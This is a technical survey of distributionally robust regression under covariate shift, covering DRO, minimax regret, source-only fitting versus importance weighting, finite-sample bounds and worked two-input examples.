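# Distributionally robust regression under input shift when the function to be learned stays fixed

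## The problem: a fixed relation, changing inputs and the worst case

Distributionally robust regression methods fit a prediction rule that must work under several possible data distributions, when training data come from only one or a few of them. They choose the rule with the best worst-case performance across all these distributions. The methods apply to many kinds of change between training and use. In the simplest kind, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and output stays fixed.

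Regression predicts a number Y from an input X, which may be one quantity or many. A predictor is a function f, and its errors are usually penalised by the squared loss, (f(X) − Y)². The predictor's risk is its average loss over a distribution. The learner has data from a source distribution P and will use the predictor on a target distribution Q. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the source data and does not correct for any difference between P and Q. With squared loss, this is ordinary least squares.

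Amos Storkey gives an example involving smoking in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Let X be a person's recent smoking habits, and let Y be 1 if that person develops lung cancer within five years and 0 if not, so that the average of Y at a given X is the probability of cancer for people with those habits. A government then bans smoking in public places. Many people smoke less, so the distribution of X changes, but the risk to someone who smokes as before stays the same. This is called covariate shift, or input shift, because the distribution of X changes while the distribution of Y given X does not. If manufacturers altered the tobacco so that the same habits carried a different risk, the distribution of Y given X would change, which is called concept shift.

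Storkey sets passive smoking aside in this example. A ban also reduces exposure to other people's smoke, which lowers the danger at any given level of personal smoking, so the shift is partly a concept shift. If X also recorded exposure to other people's smoke, the ban would again produce a pure covariate shift. The kind of shift a learner faces therefore depends partly on what the inputs measure.

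### Two things that stay fixed

The true regression function f*(x) is the average of Y at X = x. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, uses the standard model Y = f*(X) + ε, where the noise ε averages zero and is independent of X. In this model, both f* and the noise distribution stay the same in source and target under covariate shift. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, require only that the average of Y at each x be the same in source and target, so the noise may differ. This weaker assumption is enough for any claim about how far a predictor lies from f*.

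The phrase "fixed structure" can refer to the true relation f* or to the model class F, and the two are easy to confuse. F is the set of functions from which the learner chooses a predictor, such as all straight lines or all neural networks of a given shape. The learner decides to fix F in advance, whereas it is a fact about the world that f* does not change. The class is well-specified if it contains f* and misspecified if it does not, and most of the disagreement over how to handle covariate shift depends on which of these holds.

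Misspecification also comes in degrees. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, illustrate this with straight lines fitted to three different relations:

- The truth is a cubic curve on the interval from −1.5 to 2.5. No line fits the whole of it, but one line fits well between −0.5 and 0.5, so the right line to use depends on where the target inputs fall.
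- The truth bends so gently that the best line is never more than a small ε away from it. Adapting to the target can then gain very little.
- The truth is a straight line except at a single input, perhaps a cancer patient whose tumour disappeared on its own. The line remains a good predictor unless the target puts most of its weight on such patients.

A wrong model class does harm, in other words, when its errors are large and the target inputs land on them.

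### From covariate shift to a worst case

The step from covariate shift to robust regression takes a few lines of algebra. Fix an input x and write σ²(x) for the variance of the noise there. Expanding the square gives a cross term, 2(f(x) − f*(x)) times the average of the noise, and that average is zero. What remains is the conditional risk, the expected loss at this one input:

E[(f(x) − Y)² | X = x] = (f(x) − f*(x))² + σ²(x).

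Covariate shift leaves this function of x alone and changes only how often each x occurs. Averaging over the target inputs gives the target risk:

R_Q(f) = E_Q[(f(X) − f*(X))²] + E_Q[σ²(X)].

The learner's choice of f does not affect the noise term, so minimising the target risk for a given Q means making f close to f* on the inputs that are likely under Q.

A learner who knows Q can estimate this risk from source data. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, of a short course on transfer learning, split the ratio of the two joint distributions into a part for X and a part for Y given X. Under covariate shift the part for Y given X equals one and cancels. The density ratio w(x) = dQ/dP remains, which measures how much more likely an input is under the target than under the source, and

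R_Q(f) = E_P[w(X)(f(X) − Y)²].

The identity holds only if the source puts some probability wherever the target does. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) prove the converse in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*. They show that reweighting P by any non-negative function of x alone that averages one under P produces a new distribution with the same Y given X. Covariate shifts within the range of the source data are therefore equivalent to reweightings that depend only on x.

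Usually the learner does not know Q. The robust answer is to name a set U of input distributions that Q might be, called the ambiguity set, and to solve

minimise over f in F: the supremum over Q in U of R_Q(f).

This is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Yang and colleagues point out that if U contains only the training distribution, the sample version of the problem is ordinary least-squares ERM. Wen and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which the learner picks the predictor and an adversary picks the weights w(x) to maximise the loss.

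*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) distinguishes marginal DRO, where the adversary may reweight only the inputs X, from joint DRO, where it may reweight individual pairs (X, Y) of input and output. A joint adversary can pick out the pairs with large noise, so its worst case is at least as bad as the marginal one, and generally worse unless X determines Y completely. Covariate shift corresponds to the marginal version, because reweighting by Y changes the relation between X and Y that is supposed to stay fixed.

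Suppose now that the learner will rule nothing out, and lets U hold every distribution on some region of inputs. The excess part of the risk then has a simple worst case:

sup over Q of E_Q[(f(X) − f*(X))²] = sup over x of (f(x) − f*(x))².

The average error over a region cannot exceed the largest error there, and it reaches that value when the input distribution puts all its weight on the worst input, or close to it. Guarding against every covariate shift on the region therefore means making the largest error small. *Debiased Nonparametric Regression for Statistical Inference and Distributionally Robustness* (2024) makes the same point from estimation theory, noting that a bound on the largest error holds under any change in the distribution of X, while a bound on mean squared error depends on that distribution.

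Allowing every input distribution gives complete protection, but much of it is against distributions that nobody expects, which put all their weight on one point. Smaller ambiguity sets give up some of this protection. For example, capping the density ratio turns the worst-case risk into the average of the worst fraction of the conditional risks, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

### Noise and the choice between risk and regret

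Under a single Q the noise term is a constant and does no harm. Under a supremum it can matter, because the adversary may prefer inputs where the noise is high to inputs where the predictor is bad. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, construct a small case. One distribution always yields 0.1; the other yields 0 or 1 with equal chance. The learner must choose one estimate of the mean for both, either 0.3 or 0.6. (If the two distributions are the outputs at two inputs, and the estimate is a constant predictor, this is a covariate shift.)

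The estimate 0.3 has risks of 0.04 and 0.29, and the estimate 0.6 has risks of 0.25 and 0.26. DRO selects 0.6 because its worst risk is lower, even though 0.3 is closer overall to the true means of 0.1 and 0.5. Coin-toss noise that no estimate can remove accounts for 0.25 of the 0.26. Agarwal and Zhang propose using the excess risk, or regret, which is the risk minus the lowest risk that the class attains under the same distribution. The worst-case regret is 0.21 for the estimate 0.6 and 0.03 for the estimate 0.3, so this criterion selects 0.3.

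They also give a case against their own proposal. Minimizing worst-case regret can select a predictor that is slightly better than its rival under one distribution but much worse under another, where its risk is 0.9 and the rival's is 0.4. Neither criterion is right for every purpose, and the choice depends on whether unavoidable noise should count as something to protect against.

### When the class contains the truth

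Suppose that F contains the true function f*. The conditional risk of a predictor f at x is (f(x) − f*(x))² + σ²(x), so f* attains the minimum, σ²(x), at every x. Averaging over any Q gives R_Q(f*) ≤ R_Q(g) for every g in F, and taking the supremum over any ambiguity set U preserves the inequality. Therefore f* is optimal for the source, the target and the worst case, however large U is.

Wen and colleagues call this property pointwise domination, meaning that some member of the class has a conditional risk no higher than any other member's at every input. The definition does not depend on how the inputs are distributed, so no other member can have lower risk after an input shift. Feng and Tian make the same argument for likelihoods, where the gap at each x between the true model and a rival is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never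 negative. Pointwise domination does not imply a correct class, because a class with only one function satisfies it trivially, however bad that function is.

The true function f* attains the lowest worst-case risk, but other predictors may attain it too. If the noise is much larger at one input than elsewhere, a predictor can be somewhat wrong at the less noisy inputs without raising the maximum risk. Worst-case regret removes such ties, because only f* has zero regret at every input. The source data must also be sufficient to identify f*. For a line through the origin, data at one non-zero input is enough, while a very flexible class needs data at every input the target distribution may cover.

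With those provisos, ERM, reweighting and robust fitting all aim at the same function when the class is right. They come apart only because data are finite or because the class is wrong. A bound of Amortila and colleagues shows both effects side by side. Let F be a finite class with a member that is within ε of f* at every input, let outputs be bounded, and let the density ratio never exceed C. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance of ERM from f* under the target is then at most of order

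C ε² + C log(|F|/δ)/n,

where n is the number of observations and |F| the size of the class. The term with n in it comes from finite data and shrinks as data accumulate. The term C ε² comes from misspecification and never shrinks.

With unlimited data, ERM has a source error of at most ε², because it selects the predictor with the lowest source error and the class contains one with an error of at most ε². The target weights any input at most C times as heavily as the source does, so the target error is at most C ε². Amortila and colleagues construct cases that come arbitrarily close to this limit, although the class contains a predictor with a target error of only ε². In those cases, ERM selects a predictor that is exactly right over most of the source and badly wrong on the few inputs that the target weights more heavily.

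### Two inputs and three fits

A numerical example with two inputs and no noise illustrates all of this. The inputs are 1 and 2, the outputs are 1 and 4, and the class is the lines through the origin, f(x) = bx. No such line passes through both points, so the class is misspecified. The source puts weight 0.9 on input 1 and 0.1 on input 2, and the target reverses these weights. The density ratio is 1/9 at input 1 and 9 at input 2.

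ERM minimises 0.9(b − 1)² + 0.1(2b − 4)², which gives b = 17/13. Reweighting swaps the two weights, which gives b = 73/37. The minimax fit guards against every distribution on the two inputs. It makes the two errors equal in size, so b − 1 = 4 − 2b and b = 5/3.

| Fit | b | Squared error at input 1 | Squared error at input 2 | Source risk | Target risk | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
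| ERM | 1.31 | 0.09 | 1.92 | 0.28 | 1.73 | 1.92 |
| Reweighted | 1.97 | 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Minimax | 1.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Each fit performs best on the criterion it was built for. Reweighting is by far the best on the intended target but does poorly if the target turns out to resemble the source. The minimax fit isn't the best for either distribution, but its risk is 0.44 on both. ERM has nearly four times that risk on the target, even with unlimited data and no noise.

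Enlarging the ambiguity set changes the robust fit only up to a point in this example. Suppose the target weight on input 2 can lie anywhere between 0.1 and some upper limit. The robust fit is then the ordinary regression fit, reweighted to the least favourable weight in that range. With a limit of 0.2, that weight is 0.2 and the fit is b = 1.5. As the limit rises to one third, the fit rises to 5/3. Raising the limit further does not change the fit, because one third is the least favourable weight for this class.

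Unequal noise changes the result in the way that Agarwal and Zhang describe. If we add noise of variance 1 at input 1 only, the fit with the lowest worst-case risk drops to b = 1.45, towards the noisy input, and its squared error at input 2 rises from 0.44 to 1.20, although f* has not changed. The fit with the lowest worst-case regret stays at b = 5/3.

If the outputs are instead 2 and 4, again without noise, the line with b = 2 passes through both points, so the class contains f*. Both squared errors are zero at b = 2 whatever their weights, so all three methods return b = 2.

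Even when the class is right, the three methods differ on finite data, because minimax fitting and reweighting add variance and have no bias to remove. Suppose we have ten observations of this second relation, nine at input 1 and one at input 2, all with noise variance σ². All three estimates of b are correct on average, but their variances differ: 0.08σ² for ERM, 0.12σ² for a minimax fit to the average outputs at the two inputs, and 0.24σ² for the reweighted fit, which depends almost entirely on the single observation at input 2.

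### The rival answers and what they presume about the target

One approach is to fit the model to the source data unchanged. This requires no knowledge of Q at the time of fitting, but it relies entirely on the choice of model class. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that for a broad range of well-specified parametric models, no method improves on maximum likelihood from source data alone by more than a constant factor. For regression with Gaussian noise of constant variance, maximum likelihood is least squares. They argue that large modern models are close enough to well-specified for this result to matter in practice. Storkey takes a similar view for a different reason, holding that covariate shift does not in itself call for reweighting. He regards reweighting as a way to save computation by using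 a simple model locally, in the region where the target inputs lie.

Reweighting assumes much more about Q. It requires the density ratio, or at least unlabelled target inputs from which to estimate it, and the source must cover the target. But it can work even when the model class is wrong. Ge and colleagues also show that weighted maximum likelihood is minimax optimal under certain kinds of misspecification where unweighted maximum likelihood fails. According to Feng and Tian, source data alone are generally not enough, but labelled source data with target inputs are enough in many cases.

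DRO falls between these because it requires specifying a set of distributions that contains Q, but not Q itself. Choosing the set means making an assumption about which distributions are possible. In the two-point case, the minimax fit required knowing only that no third input would appear. Sets of reweighted populations cannot cover inputs that the source never produced. Sets based on the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into another, can cover them, but a common version keeps each output the same when its input moves, so it does not hold f* strictly fixed. Yang and colleagues describe the general difficulty that a ball around the source large enough to cover the shifts that matter may also contain shifts that could never arise, while a smaller ball may leave out some that matter.

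The remaining answer is to learn about Q from several environments, which are labelled parts of the training data such as different hospitals or regions. Differences among the environments indicate which directions of change are plausible, or which relations hold everywhere. This approach assumes that the target will differ from the source in ways already seen across the environments. Several of these methods start from causal models in which a shift may affect X, Y and hidden variables together. They therefore address a wider problem than covariate shift, because the distribution of Y given X may also change.

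## The case for fitting the source data unchanged

The argument for ignoring covariate shift depends on the model class containing the function to be learned. The competing methods then differ only in how much random error they add, and fitting the source data unchanged usually adds the least.

In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) proved a version of this for very large samples. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable. Shimodaira studied variants that weight each observation according to its input, and showed that in this limit equal weights are optimal when the model is correct, while the density ratio is the optimal weight when the model is wrong. For moderate samples, the best weights fall somewhere between these two, and Shimodaira chose them with an information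 criterion, which estimates the expected loss.

A line through the origin shows why equal weights win. Let Y = bX + ε with noise variance σ², and give an observation at x the weight w(x). In large samples, the variance of the weighted least-squares estimate of b is close to

(σ²/n) · E_P[w(X)²X²] / (E_P[w(X)X²])².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is never less than σ²/(n E_P[X²]), which is its value for constant weights. An observation whose input is rare under the target still carries information about b, and reweighting discards part of that information.

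Ge and colleagues point out that this result holds only in the limit of infinite data, and that it compares maximum likelihood only with other weighted likelihoods, so a different kind of method might still do better.

### Bounds for finite samples

Ge and colleagues close both gaps for a broad range of parametric models. Their loss is the negative log-likelihood, which for Gaussian noise of variance 1 is half the squared error plus a constant. Suppose the model has d parameters with true value β*, and the sample size n is large enough. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the target excess risk of maximum likelihood is at most

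c · Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n,

where c is a fixed constant and Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and the target. Each is the average matrix of second derivatives of the loss at β*, over source inputs for I_S and over target inputs for I_T. In linear regression with noise variance 1, I_S is simply E_P[XXᵀ] and I_T is E_Q[XXᵀ].

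The trace comes from combining two approximations. The parameter error has covariance of about I_S⁻¹/n, so it is large in directions where the source inputs barely vary. The target excess risk is about half the squared parameter error, weighted by I_T, so errors matter most in directions where the target inputs vary a lot. The expected excess risk is therefore about Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(2n). Without a shift, the trace equals d and the formula reduces to the usual d/(2n).

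The theorem's technical conditions are mild. The sample averages of the loss's first and second derivatives must converge to their expected values at roughly the usual rate, the third derivative must stay bounded, and the sample loss must have a single minimum. Requiring a correct model is more demanding, because the model must be correct about the whole distribution of Y given X, not just f*. For example, if the noise variance changes with x, least squares still converges to the right line, but it is no longer maximum likelihood. It would then be more accurate to weight each observation by the inverse of its noise variance, though these weights don't depend on the target distribution.

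Ge and colleagues also prove a lower bound, with the two input distributions fixed and β* allowed to lie anywhere in a given ball. Once n is large enough, every estimator has an expected target excess risk of at least about Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n) for some β* in the ball. Since the input distributions are fixed in advance, the bound also covers estimators designed with full knowledge of Q. A better estimator could in principle lower the constant from the 1/2 above toward 1/50, but this possible improvement does not grow with the size of the shift.

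*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) analyses an estimator that combines estimated density ratios with a preliminary regression. Even if the estimated ratios are wrong, its excess risk in well-specified parametric models falls at the rate 1/n, where n is now the smaller of the source and target sample sizes. Plain maximum likelihood already achieves a 1/n rate without any target data.

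### Why the density ratio does not matter

Neither of Ge and colleagues' bounds requires the density ratio to be bounded or the source to overlap with the target. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the target inputs are spread evenly from 2 to 3, and the model is a straight line with an intercept. Reweighting is impossible without overlap, but the trace is finite. It is 50, compared with 2 without a shift, so maximum likelihood needs about 25 times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

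A parametric model fitted in one region can predict in another because its few parameters determine the function everywhere. If a line is fitted to inputs below 1 and used at inputs up to 3, the guarantee depends on the function staying linear up to 3, which cannot be checked with the source data. More flexible models have to rely on overlap between the source and target inputs. One example is kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth functions without assuming a fixed formula. According to *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025), it stays minimax optimal without weights, given a suitable penalty, when the ratio of target to source input density is bounded.

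Ge and colleagues work through three models. In linear regression, they take source inputs that are standard Gaussian in d dimensions and target inputs with mean α and variance τ² in every direction, so the trace is ‖α‖² + τ²d. With d = 100 and τ = 1, moving the mean by 5 raises the trace only from 100 to 125, but moving the mean by 30 raises the trace to 1,000. The sample size at which the bound takes effect also grows, from order d for a small shift to order d³ for a large one.

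Their second model is logistic regression, where Y is 0 or 1 and the probability that Y = 1 depends only on xᵀβ*. The target distribution moves every input a distance r perpendicular to β*. This changes none of the true probabilities, but the trace rises from order d to order d + r². The estimated coefficients have a small error in the direction of the shift, and moving the inputs by r magnifies it.

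The remaining model is phase retrieval, where Y is (Xᵀβ*)² plus noise. Here β* and −β* fit equally well, so the loss has no single minimum, but Ge and colleagues prove the same d + r² bound by a separate argument. With ten inputs and r = 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound takes effect only at 20,000 observations in logistic regression and 200 million in phase retrieval. They acknowledge that the logistic figure may be higher than necessary. For models like these, the theory is more useful for understanding how error grows with the shift than for predicting the accuracy achieved with a particular sample.

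### The price of a shift

Linear regression has an exact formula that makes the cost easy to see. Let Σ_S and Σ_T be the covariance matrices of the source and target inputs, both with mean zero. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, show that with Gaussian inputs and n > d + 1, the expected excess squared error of least squares on the target is

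σ² · Tr(Σ_T Σ_S⁻¹) / (n − d − 1).

For example, two uncorrelated inputs might have variances of 1 and 0.01 in the source and 1 and 1 in the target. The trace is then 1/1 + 1/0.01 = 101, compared with 2 if there were no shift. With 1,003 observations and σ² = 1, the expected target error is 0.101 instead of 0.002. Reducing it to 0.002 takes 50,503 observations, about fifty times as many.

Almost all of the extra error comes from the second input. The source barely varies it, so the data give only an imprecise estimate of its coefficient, but predictions on the target depend on that coefficient as much as on the other one. Reweighting cannot supply the missing information, and it makes the estimate worse because a few extreme observations would dominate the weighted fit. The density ratio is proportional to exp(49.5x²), where x is the second input, and its square has an infinite average under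 the source.

The lower bound of Ge and colleagues implies that, with large samples, no other method can reduce this error by more than a constant factor. The learner can still reduce it by collecting source data in which the second input varies more, or by using prior knowledge of the coefficients.

### When the coefficients are known to be small

Prior knowledge of the coefficients matters most when data are scarce relative to the number of dimensions or the size of the shift. In the last example, least squares has an expected target error of 1.01 with 103 observations. If the learner knows that the coefficient vector has length at most 0.5, always predicting zero is better even though the model is correct, because the error of predicting zero cannot exceed 0.25.

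The usual remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients. In a direction where the source variance is s, it multiplies the least-squares coefficient by s/(s + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Ridge therefore shrinks coefficients most in the directions where the source varies least, whether or not the target depends on those directions.

Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, let the target decide where to shrink. They assume that β has length at most B and that the learner has unlabelled target inputs, from which it can estimate Σ_T. They show that the best estimator that is linear in the outputs first computes ordinary least squares and then multiplies the result by a matrix C. The matrix minimises

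B² · ‖(C − I)ᵀ Σ_T (C − I)‖ + (σ²/n) · Tr(Σ_T C Σ_S⁻¹ Cᵀ),

where ‖·‖ is the largest eigenvalue, I is the identity matrix and Σ_S is computed from the source sample. The first term is the squared bias for the least favourable β, and the second is the variance. Setting C = I gives least squares, which has no bias.

This is a convex problem that a computer can solve efficiently. If Σ_S and Σ_T have the same axes, it has an explicit solution, which multiplies the coefficient in a direction with target variance t by 1 − λ/√t, or by zero if that number is negative. The coefficients set to zero are those in directions with low target variance, which matter least to the target.

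The difference from ridge can be large. Suppose 901 inputs have equal source variances, each least-squares coefficient has an independent error of variance 1, and β has length at most 3. The target variance is 1 for the first input and 0.01 for each of the others. Since the source variances are equal, ridge shrinks every coefficient by the same factor.

| Estimator | Factor on the first coefficient | Factor on the other 900 | Worst-case target error |
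|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Ridge with the best penalty | 0.47 | 0.47 | 4.74 |
| Minimax linear | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

This is consistent with the results of Ge and colleagues, whose bounds apply to large samples. With 100 times as much data, the worst-case error is 0.10 for least squares and 0.054 for the minimax linear estimator. With 10,000 times as much, the two errors are within 1% of each other. The bound on the coefficients makes little difference once the data constrain them more tightly than the bound does.

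Lei and colleagues also show that if β is drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution that favours no direction, ridge with the right penalty minimises the average target error for any target distribution, so knowing the target does not help. In the worst case over β, however, knowing the target can help, because even the best-tuned ridge can be worse than the minimax linear estimator by a factor of order d^(1/4).

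Their proof leaves open whether a non-linear estimator could do much better. If the covariance matrices share the same axes, or if the target inputs vary in only one direction, the minimax linear estimator's risk is at most 1.25 times the lowest possible. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) settle the general case in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*. They prove a lower bound for all estimators, for any pair of covariance matrices and with β confined to any ellipsoid. They then show that applying a linear transformation, which they call a preconditioner, to the source fit matches this bound up to constants. Their estimator is essentially the one Lei and colleagues proposed.

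The optimal procedure therefore still begins by fitting the source data without weights. It then uses the target inputs only through their covariance matrix, which is much easier to estimate than a density ratio. Lei and colleagues show that having many more unlabelled target inputs than dimensions is enough, provided the input distribution has light tails.

### When plain gradient descent is enough

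Liu and colleagues also show that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the coefficients after each observation, can reach the optimal rate even when neither covariance matrix is known. Starting from zero, SGD first fits the coefficients along directions with large source variance and leaves the rest close to zero. This has the same effect as a preconditioner that keeps the high-variance directions and discards the others. Adding momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, lets SGD fit more directions from the same data.

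Their conditions assume that the source variance in the i-th direction falls like i^(−a), with a > 1. A second number, s, measures how small the coefficients must be in low-variance directions. An ordinary bound on the length of the coefficient vector corresponds to s = 1, and smaller values of s allow larger coefficients in those directions. Plain SGD is optimal, up to logarithms, when s is at least 1 − 1/a, and momentum extends the range down to (a − 1)²/(a(2a − 1)). For a = 2, these limits are 1/2 and 1/6. The target must not favour low-variance directions too strongly, a condition that every target with a bounded density ratio meets. The results concern the worst case over a class of targets and assume well-chosen step sizes and momentum.

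Even where SGD is optimal, its source error can be a poor guide to its target error. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the target depends about equally on the first d₀ coefficients, while SGD learns only about n^(1/(a+1)) of them from n observations. The target error barely falls until n reaches about d₀^(a+1), then drops quickly. With a = 2 and d₀ = 10, the drop comes at around 1,000 observations, while the source error falls steadily throughout. They suggest this as a simple model of how large language models can suddenly improve at a task as training data grow.

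### Models with more parameters than observations

Modern models often have more parameters than observations and can fit every training output exactly. Reweighting then has no effect, because a fit with zero error on every observation has zero loss under any positive weights. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* that gradient descent converges to the same estimator with or without the weights. For these models, fitting the source data unchanged may be the only option in practice, unless the learner adds a penalty or stops training early.

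Tripuraneni and colleagues study random-feature regression, a simplified neural network. The inputs pass through a first layer of fixed random weights, and ridge regression then fits the output to the resulting features. They derive the exact target error in the limit where the numbers of observations, input variables and features all grow in proportion.

They call a shift hard if the target has the same total variance as the source but puts relatively more of it into directions where the source varies little. Hard shifts increase the error if the noise is not too large. With more features than observations and no ridge penalty, adding features reduces the error on both source and target and narrows the gap between them. The target error is then a linear function of the source error across models of different sizes. For a hard shift the slope is at least 1, so when the source error falls,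 the target error falls by at least as much.

They also find that as the number of features goes to infinity, the best ridge penalty becomes the same for every target with the same total variance. A learner could therefore tune the penalty on source data alone with no loss in performance. This is not true in smaller models. When there are fewer features than observations, the best penalty for a hard shift is much stronger than the one tuned on source data.

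These results assume Gaussian inputs and a linear true function whose random coefficients have no preferred direction. Lei and colleagues found ridge regression to be optimal for every target under the same assumption about the coefficients. So the random-feature theory supports source-only fitting for a typical coefficient vector β, but guarantees nothing for the least favourable one.

In later work, Tang and colleagues drop the assumption of random coefficients and study which shifts an over-parameterised linear model can tolerate. They consider source inputs that vary strongly in a few major directions and weakly in many minor ones. Ridge regression can then fit the noise in the training data and still predict well, because the effect of the noise is spread over the minor directions, where new inputs have little variance. They prove that this remains true under covariate shift if the shift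 in the major directions is moderate and the target's total variance in the minor directions is at most a constant multiple of the source's. The result does not depend on how that variance is distributed among the minor directions.

Experiments on images are consistent with this account. Mallinar and colleagues (2024) found in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* that blurring the test images reduced the error of an interpolating linear model, while adding noise increased it. Blurring removes fine detail, which accounts for little of the variance in ordinary images, whereas noise adds variance in every direction. They saw the same pattern in neural networks when the input dimension exceeded the number of training examples.

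Ridge can do badly if the target inputs vary a lot in the minor directions. Tang and colleagues construct cases in which its excess risk falls no faster than 1/√n. In the same cases, principal component regression, which uses only the major directions of the source inputs, achieves a rate of 1/n if the true coefficients lie mostly in those directions. Like ridge, it needs no target data, but choosing between the two methods requires some idea of the directions in which the target inputs will vary.

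## The case for using the known target inputs

Learners often have target inputs long before they have target outputs. A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere already has its own patients' records, even if it must wait years to learn which of them fall ill. These unlabelled records show which inputs the model will receive. The usual method reweights the source data to resemble the target data. A less familiar method leaves the source data as they are and makes predictions more cautious where target inputs are common and source inputs are rare.

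### Reweighting and the density ratio

Let p and q be the densities of the source and target inputs, so that w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Importance weighting chooses the predictor f that minimises

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the n source observations. Because R_Q(f) = E_P[w(X)(f(X) − Y)²], this average is an unbiased estimate of the target risk for any f chosen in advance, whether or not the model class contains f*.

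In practice the learner has to estimate w from two samples of inputs. Estimating p and q separately and then dividing turns small errors in p into large errors in w wherever p is close to zero. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) describes estimating the ratio directly as more efficient.

Kernel mean matching is one such method. It looks for weights wᵢ on the source inputs that make their weighted average agree with the target average on a large set of features φ, such as x, x² and other functions of x. With m target inputs x′ⱼ, it minimises

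‖(1/n) Σ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ φ(x′ⱼ)‖²,

keeping each weight between zero and a cap. A kernel lets the computer handle infinitely many features at once, and standard software for quadratic programming solves the problem.

Direct ratio fitting estimates a whole function r(x) by least squares. The learner never observes w, but

E_P[(r(X) − w(X))²] = E_P[r(X)²] − 2E_Q[r(X)] + E_P[w(X)²],

because E_P[w(X)r(X)] equals E_Q[r(X)]. The last term does not depend on r, and the learner can estimate the other two from the samples. A classifier offers another route. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, train a logistic regression to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the two samples are equally large, the odds that x comes from the target estimate w(x).

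### What weighting gains when the class is wrong

When a parametric model is correct, fitting the source data unchanged is already close to optimal, so the argument for weights rests on misspecification. Ge and colleagues give a finite-sample bound for this case. Let β_Q be the parameters with the lowest target risk, and suppose that w never exceeds a constant C. If n is large enough, weighted maximum likelihood has, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, a target excess risk of at most

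c · Tr(G H⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n.

Here c is a fixed constant and d is the number of parameters. H is the Hessian of the loss averaged over the target distribution, and G is E_P[w(X)² g gᵀ], where g is the gradient of the loss for a single observation. Both H and G are evaluated at β_Q. The parameter estimate has covariance of about H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n, and H converts that error into risk. Because G contains squared weights, an observation with weight 10 adds 100 times as much to it as the same observation with weight 1.

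The matching lower bound for misspecified models applies much less widely than the one for correct models. It covers only input distributions and model classes that Ge and colleagues chose in order to prove it, so whether weighting is optimal in other misspecified problems remains open.

In a slightly changed version of the earlier example with two inputs, reweighting needs a few hundred samples before it beats ERM. The source still puts weight 0.9 on input 1 and the target only 0.1, but the average outputs are now 1.9 and 4, with noise of variance 1, so the line with b = 2 is nearly right. In large samples, the excess target error is about 0.016 + 2.8/n for ERM and 8.8/n for the reweighted fit.

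| Observations | ERM | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.0088 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.0009 |

The two fits perform equally well at about 360 observations. Below that number, the learner does better with ERM's slightly wrong line. With the original outputs of 1 and 4, ERM's permanent error is 100 times larger, and weighting does better after very few observations.

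### What the weights cost

A simple calculation gives the price in observations. Suppose the noise has variance σ² at every input. The weighted average of the noise over n source observations then has variance σ² E_P[w²]/n, which is the variance of an ordinary average over n/E_P[w²] observations from the target. If the source is N(0,1) and the target is N(2,1), the density ratio is w(x) = exp(2x − 2), and

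E_P[w²] = E_P[exp(4X − 4)] = e⁴ ≈ 55.

1,000 source observations are about as useful as 18 target observations. Half the target inputs lie above 2, but only about 23 of the 1,000 source inputs do.

Fitting a line gives a larger error than estimating an average, because the slope depends heavily on the extreme inputs. For a straight line with an intercept, the large-sample excess target error of the weighted fit is 6e⁴σ²/n, or about 328σ²/n. If the true relation is a line, the unweighted fit has an error of only 6σ²/n.

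The effective sample size falls quickly as the shift grows. Moving the mean by s standard deviations gives E_P[w²] = exp(s²). At three standard deviations this is e⁹, about 8,100, so 1,000 observations are worth less than one. Small shifts in many inputs can have the same effect, since moving each of 100 independent inputs by 0.3 standard deviations also gives e⁹. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, note that known guarantees for importance weighting require E_P[w²] to be finite, and that without this a few observations can dominate the fit.

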